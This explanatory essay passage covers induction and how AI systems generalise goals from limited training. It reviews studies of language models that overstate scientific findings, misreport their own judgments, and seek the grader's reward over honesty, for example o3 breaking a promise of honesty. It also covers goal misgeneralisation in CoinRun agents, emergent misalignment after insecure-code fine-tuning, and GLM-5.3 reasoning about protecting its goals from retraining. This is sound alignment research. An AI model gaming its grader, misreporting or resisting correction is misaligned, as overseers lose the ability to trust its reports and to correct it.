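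The result depends entirely on the sampling assumption. If someone picked the numbers without regard to the rule and then checked whether each one fitted, all three rules would predict "yes" for 20, 70 and 40 with certainty, so their probabilities would stay at 1/3 each. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when told that the examples came from the category itself, but did not follow it consistently.

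Random draws also make missing cases informative. Gold's teacher could hold back the number 7 indefinitely. But if 7 should make up 1% of random draws and doesn't appear in 460 of them, the odds of "all numbers except 7" over "all numbers" rise by a factor of about 100. Muggleton applied this kind of reasoning to logic programs in 1996 and showed that a Bayesian learner can reach an arbitrarily low expected error from positive examples alone.

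The size principle can also make a learner too cautious. If a chemist's samples of copper all come from one mine because it is nearby, a learner that treats them as random draws will increasingly favour a law about copper from that mine over a law about all copper.

### Counterexamples, exceptions and abstention

The company can also reduce its risk by searching for counterexamples where they seem most likely. If one message in 200 is in Welsh, a random sample would need about 63,000 messages to include 316 Welsh ones, while a search for Welsh messages needs only those 316. This saves work only if somebody suspects that language matters.

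Another option is a rule with exceptions, such as "a message with this link is spam unless it comes from a supplier". In a logic program, this becomes

spam(X) ← link(X), not from_supplier(X)

The program treats a message as not from a supplier unless it can prove otherwise. If the company adds a new supplier to its records, the program withdraws its conclusion about that supplier's messages. In classical logic, by contrast, adding premises never removes a conclusion. Rules with exceptions let a learner keep a useful generalisation after a counterexample.

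A learner can make any rule fit its examples by adding enough exceptions, but eventually it is only listing cases. A message-length score discourages this by adding the bits needed to state each exception. Naming one message out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so naming three takes about 30, and "unless it comes from a supplier" scores better if it takes fewer bits than that. Even a well-chosen exception covers only the kinds of case that someone has recorded, so the program will delete a real order if it comes from a supplier missing from the list.

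The company could abstain outside the tested range by deleting only English messages with the link and having staff read the rest. After 998 successes, the probability that all English messages with the link are spam is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.45/999), or about 0.9992, which is above the threshold. If one message in 200 is in Welsh, reading those messages costs about $5. Deleting them would add an expected loss of about $91,000, because there is a 9% chance that the rule holds only for English messages.

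For this company, abstaining is the best first step, and a search among Welsh messages could later extend the tested range. A tested range is harder to define when inputs differ in thousands of ways. Every new message differs from earlier ones, so a system that abstained because of any difference would never act.

### Language models that broaden scientific findings

Scientists limit a claim by stating whom they studied, for how long and at what dose. A summary that omits these limits can turn a result about one sample into a general law. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

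The researchers classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantifier, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One original text reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in certain young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

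The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, and how many of their summaries did. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across the models, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%. For the full articles, the odds were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by medical experts. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

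These figures measure changes in wording. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims, and a present-tense statement can be accurate. The original texts are not always cautious either. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate the strength of claims in articles and found that, outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections. Even a faithful summary of an abstract may therefore claim too much.

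Readers also differ in how broadly they interpret the same sentence. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two models to rate findings such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" on a five-point scale, from applying only to the people studied to applying to everyone. Biomedical researchers rated such sentences about 0.5 points lower than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.5 higher. When asked how best to report a result, 6% of people chose an unqualified general statement, compared with 52% of ChatGPT-5's responses. DeepSeek usually chose "this study suggests", as most people did.

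Newer systems still overstate their evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for documents and write reports. For each main conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support, and another searched for evidence against the conclusion or limits on it. A judge model then compared the conclusion with everything they found. On every set of questions, the judge rated at least 22% of each system's conclusions as materially too strong, and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's adverse ratings in a sample.

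The systems often had not read their sources. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. The instructions alone reduced the share to 44%, and the documents alone to 51%.

A model may also judge the evidence correctly and still report it badly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgments and their reports. Zyskind then built each answer from the model's own judgment and separate checks of the papers it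 cited, which raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question unstudied from 8% to 95%.

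## How do AI systems form general goals from limited training?

A model that judges the evidence correctly and then misreports it has learned a habit that nobody meant to teach it. Its developers wanted it to learn a goal, such as giving honest answers, that applies in every situation, including those that arise after training. But they could reward or correct its behavior in only finitely many situations.

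### How a goal resembles a law, and where the resemblance ends

Let s stand for any situation that a system could face, and let G(s) be the action that best serves a goal G in that situation. If we ignore honest mistakes, "the system pursues G" is a universal statement:

∀s (in situation s, the system does G(s)).

Training checks whether the system acts as goal G recommends in a finite list of situations, s₁ to sₙ. If another goal H recommends the same actions in all of them, the system earns the same reward whichever goal it acquires, much as the emeralds examined so far fit both "green" and "grue". Its inductive bias then determines what it does where G and H first recommend different actions. Training can also succeed without producing any goal. For example, case listing, in which a table stores one good action for each training situation, would earn full reward.

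People use the word "goal" to mean several different things. Suppose developers train a model to write programs, and they use automatic tests to score each program. Researchers call the process that assigns the score the grader.

- The model has a learned disposition, which is a tendency to act in certain ways, such as doing whatever makes the tests pass. It may have no internal representation of this tendency.
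- It may have a belief about its own goals. If a user asks, it might answer that it tries to write correct programs, and that could be false.
- It may have beliefs about what others want, for example that users want a program that works and that the grader looks only at the tests.

Two models with the same beliefs about users and graders can still behave differently if one acts on the users' wishes and the other acts on the graders'.

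Unlike a belief, including a belief about goals, a disposition is neither true nor false, so the analogy between learned goals and universal beliefs is limited. A blue emerald refutes "all emeralds are green", but when a game-playing agent runs past the coin it was supposed to collect, nothing refutes its tendency to run to the right. The tendency conflicts only with what the designers wanted, and an agent that knew every fact about the game could still have it. Learning more facts therefore does not correct a wrong goal unless training turns those facts into feedback.

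An AI system's beliefs about its goals can affect what those goals become. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a language model that occasionally reasoned, without any prompting, that a misaligned action might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The goals it was protecting appeared to be ones its developers intended, but the same reasoning could preserve unintended goals.

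### Many reward functions explain the same behaviour

Researchers usually describe a goal as a reward function, which assigns numbers to states or actions. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, A or B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. We see that it always moves from A to B and then stays there.

If the robot is perfectly rational, any reward function that gives more for being in B than in A explains this. The rewards for A and B could be 0 and 1, 0 and 100, or 5 and 6. They could also be equal, because then every way of behaving is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out this ambiguity in 2000, in early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour.

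Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes which behaviour is best. The ambiguity becomes harmful when somebody opens a third room, C. A reward function that gives 1 for B and 0 for C fits everything we have seen, and so does one that gives 1 for B and 2 for C, but the robot stays in B under the first and leaves under the second. We could settle this by watching the robot with room C open, and in principle we could remove all the harmful ambiguity by watching a rational agent in enough different environments.

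That no longer works if the agent may be irrational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and many pairs of p and R produce the same policy. The table gives three pairs that fit the robot.

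| Planner | Reward for moving from A | Reward for staying in A | Reward for moving from B | Reward for staying in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Follows the observed policy whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can't determine a robot's goals from its behavior alone. The same actions could come from a robot that always picks the highest reward, one that has the opposite reward function and always picks the lowest, or one that ignores rewards and acts out of habit, with no preferences. Observing the robot in more environments doesn't help, because for any policy in any environment, we can pair each of these three ways of choosing actions with a reward function that fits the behavior.

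A preference for simple hypotheses often solves this kind of problem, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table each need only a few instructions beyond the policy, so they are among the simplest. A realistic account of a person, which includes their actual wishes, forgetfulness and loss aversion, contains more information and should take a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length, so the realistic account has an alternative of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite.

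The choice of language matters here, as it does for Solomonoff's prior, but to design a language that favours the right account, we would already need to know that account. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", such as which actions count as mistakes, which behaviour alone cannot supply. They treat this as a case of Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

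An AI that tries to serve a person without such assumptions has no safe fallback. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function compatible with the evidence. The theorem is about human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent, so researchers who infer an AI system's goal from its behaviour face the same difficulty.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they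 generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues gave one of the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, such as getting stuck or running into an enemy. Under their formal definition, an agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and its path is, on average, better explained by the pursuit of some reward function than by an arbitrary rule.

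They produced the effect in other games too.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

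In the maze with the line, the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, excluding cases in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Training gave it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the choice came from its inductive bias. The designers would have counted the same behaviour as a success if they had wanted yellow objects, so the choice was not a mistake in itself.

Even "move right" is an interpretation of the CoinRun agent's behaviour. The agent might have been heading for the left-facing side of a tall wall, and researchers needed further experiments to favour the direction over the wall. The part of the agent that chose actions had learned a direction, while the part that estimated future reward had learned a location, so it isn't obvious that such an agent has a single goal.

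### Broad changes from narrow training

A small agent in a video game has little to generalise from except the game. A language model can draw on everything it learned from text, and a small amount of further training can change its behaviour far outside the topic of that training.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so on those questions. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same code, but the users asked for insecure code because they needed it for a computer security class. The broad misalignment almost disappeared.

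The original examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a much broader one, "act against the interests of the person asking". When a class explains the request for insecure code, the examples no longer fit the broader rule. A learner that followed the size principle would have preferred the narrow rule in both cases, because every example was about code. Something else must have led the models to favour the broad rule, probably what they had learned before.

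*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The misalignment was broad but affected some questions more than others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The researchers also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow examples equally well without the broad change, but did not find a strong one. The training examples and the unrelated questions shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions, which suggests the model had made one general change rather than many separate ones.

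A model's behaviour can also shift broadly without becoming harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then behaved in other contexts as though it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The rule "use the old names for birds" would have been enough to fit the examples, but someone who wrote those names in earnest would most likely have lived at that time. The model's generalization was quite reasonable as an inference about the author of the examples, but much too broad for learning a list of bird names.

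### What models can report about their own policies

Fine-tuning can also change what a model reports about itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions about economic decisions in which the chosen answer was always the riskier option. The examples never used the word "risk" or described this policy. The models still correctly described themselves as risk-seeking when later asked about their attitude to risk. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also reported that their code was insecure.

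A model could in principle learn about its own dispositions the way an outside observer would, by generalising from a record of its choices. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether models also have some access to their dispositions that this record does not provide. The researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and compared them with other models trained on the same data. The models predicted themselves better than the other models predicted them. Their confidence also matched their accuracy, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is fairly good evidence that models have some such access.

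But "I am risk-seeking" is a general law about the speaker, and the researchers tested it only where they already knew the answer. A CoinRun agent that could talk might truthfully report that it had always gone to the coin, but that report would not help predict what it would do once someone moved the coin.

### Acting on what the grader rewards

Unlike a CoinRun agent, a language model can form beliefs about its grader, so it can acquire the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that serves its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

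In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on invented memos, articles and textbooks that described what the grader and another authority preferred, but never how AI models behaved.

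They made two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the Python language, and users who prefer explicit loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

R(grader favours comprehensions, users favour loops) − R(grader favours loops, users favour comprehensions).

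A positive result means that the model's behaviour follows the grader. The test needs an opposing authority because, in earlier trials with only one authority, models inferred that the others probably agreed with it, so a model that wrote comprehensions might have been trying to please its users. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for each.

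Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as having opposite preferences between honesty and completing the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

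| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. On 14 coding evaluations about neutral style choices, models also tended to follow the grader more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the law, behaviour changed comparatively little during training. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

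The design is strong because the researchers changed one belief and observed the effect, whereas most earlier evidence came from reading models' reasoning. It still has gaps. For the early version of o3, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out an unnoticed difference between the documents about graders and those about other authorities, and they limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested.

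The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two training runs differ in many ways, so this doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it does mean that reinforcement learning with a program as grader does not always produce a reward-seeker.

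### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 50 of them correct, and the grader rewards only correctness. Flattering remarks appear in 30 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. If training simply replaced all the answers with copies of the correct ones, the share with flattery would rise from 50% to 60%. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the same figure. If w is an answer's reward and z is 1 when the trait is present and 0 when it is absent, the average of z changes by

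Cov(w, z) / (average w) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10.

The covariance Cov(w, z) measures how much reward and trait vary together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated this with a small artificial policy trained by GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models. Reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer, and one that no action displayed could not change in frequency.

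In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors set out a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits spread. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Training on more kinds of task could favor a general strategy over tricks specific to each kind. Suppose a model makes a million attempts during training, split evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, it gets 100,000 attempts to learn the tricks for each, but with a thousand kinds it gets only 1,000. The strategy "work out what the grader checks, then do that" applies to every task. If practice on one task carries over fully to the rest, this strategy can benefit from up to a million attempts in both cases.

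*Physics of RL* builds a toy model of the same idea. The model classes each attempt as reward-seeking or not, and whichever approach earns more reward becomes more frequent. Skill at each approach grows with practice, up to the same maximum, and some of it carries over to similar environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective or improves faster. Practice accumulates across many environments, and in the cases studied, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant however rare it was at the start. The number of environments needed followed a roughly straight line against reward-seeking's starting probability on a log-log plot.

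The model assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. It also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking approach, which its author considers unrealistic. A commenter objected that the model leaves out the training needed to learn a skill. If reward-seeking needs the ordinary skill anyway, as it well might, developing that skill further could be the easier way to earn reward. Another problem is that the argument applies to every general strategy, including arithmetic and trying to work out what the user wants, since these also carry over between tasks. Whether variety favours reward-seeking over the intended goal depends on which earns more reward, and the toy model doesn't determine that.

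### More varied examples

Developers can train on a wider range of situations in the hope that fewer wrong goals will fit them all. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin in a wider range of places. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level.

Variety in training helps much more when it is in the feature that distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one. *CoinRun* (2023) used 100,000 different training levels, but the standard agent still learned the wrong goal because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the agent kept using location as a guide even when the cheese could appear in various places near the corner, and it stopped only when that region was quite large.

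Reward-seeking is harder to remove by training on a wider range of situations. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also earns full reward in the new situations, so training doesn't correct it. If van der Weij and colleagues' prediction is right, the wider range could even make the problem worse.

### Examples that separate rival goals

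A system can learn more from a few well-chosen examples than from many ordinary ones. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. Those levels, like the test of 1, 2, 3 in Wason's experiment, are cases where the rival hypotheses make different predictions.

However, the designers must first think of the rival goal, and they must be able to reward the right choice. The agent in *CoinRun* did not need that reward. It continued learning without reward in levels where the coin and the end of the level were in different places, and the paper reports that it generalised to the coin. Such levels can show a learner that the two goals differ, but not which one the designers meant, so the learner's built-in assumptions had to favour the coin.

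No choice of examples can make reward favour the intended goal over perfect reward-seeking. In any training situation, a reward-seeker with accurate beliefs takes the action that the grader scores highest. A model with the intended goal scores the same when the grader is right but lower when the grader is wrong, and training then pushes it towards what the grader rewards. Reward could favour the intended goal only if the reward-seeker misjudged the grader or incurred some penalty for its extra reasoning. Examples where the two goals lead to different actions are still useful as tests, which is how the invented documents about graders were used. But if a developer finds a reward-seeker and trains it on the test it failed, the model may only learn what that test rewards.

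### Reasons in place of bare rules

A developer can also try to influence how a model generalises by explaining the examples. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document that it uses in training. It replaced a list of standalone principles and mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic worries that a model could learn a broad lesson from a narrow rule. For instance, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

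The insecure-code experiment supports the idea, since identical code had very different effects depending on why the user wanted it. Developers have used a related method, inoculation prompting, against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in its tests. Training on such behaviour can make a model misaligned in other situations. Developers therefore tell the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that it doesn't learn to defy its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted generalisation.

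Some evidence suggests that good traits can also generalise as broadly as bad ones. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, targeting traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, improved models on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B in 100 training steps. The model improved in areas it had not been trained on and was harder to push into a harmful persona. Results on two other models were much weaker, which Samyani and Jozdien attributed to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. Neither study compared explained reasons with bare rules, so both are stronger evidence for training on broad traits than for the constitution's practice of explaining its reasons.

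A model can also learn to repeat an explanation without acting on it. A reward-seeker would give good reasons for honesty whenever it believed the grader was looking for them. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that alignment training carries over less well to new situations when a model is more aware of its graders. And a model that has learned reasons for its goals may also find reasons to protect them from change, as GLM-5.3 seemed to do.

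The constitution partly allows for this. Because training may have left Claude with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, it is generally supposed to put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. This priority is meant to hold even where Claude's other goals have generalised wrongly, but Claude also has to learn it from training that covers finitely many situations.
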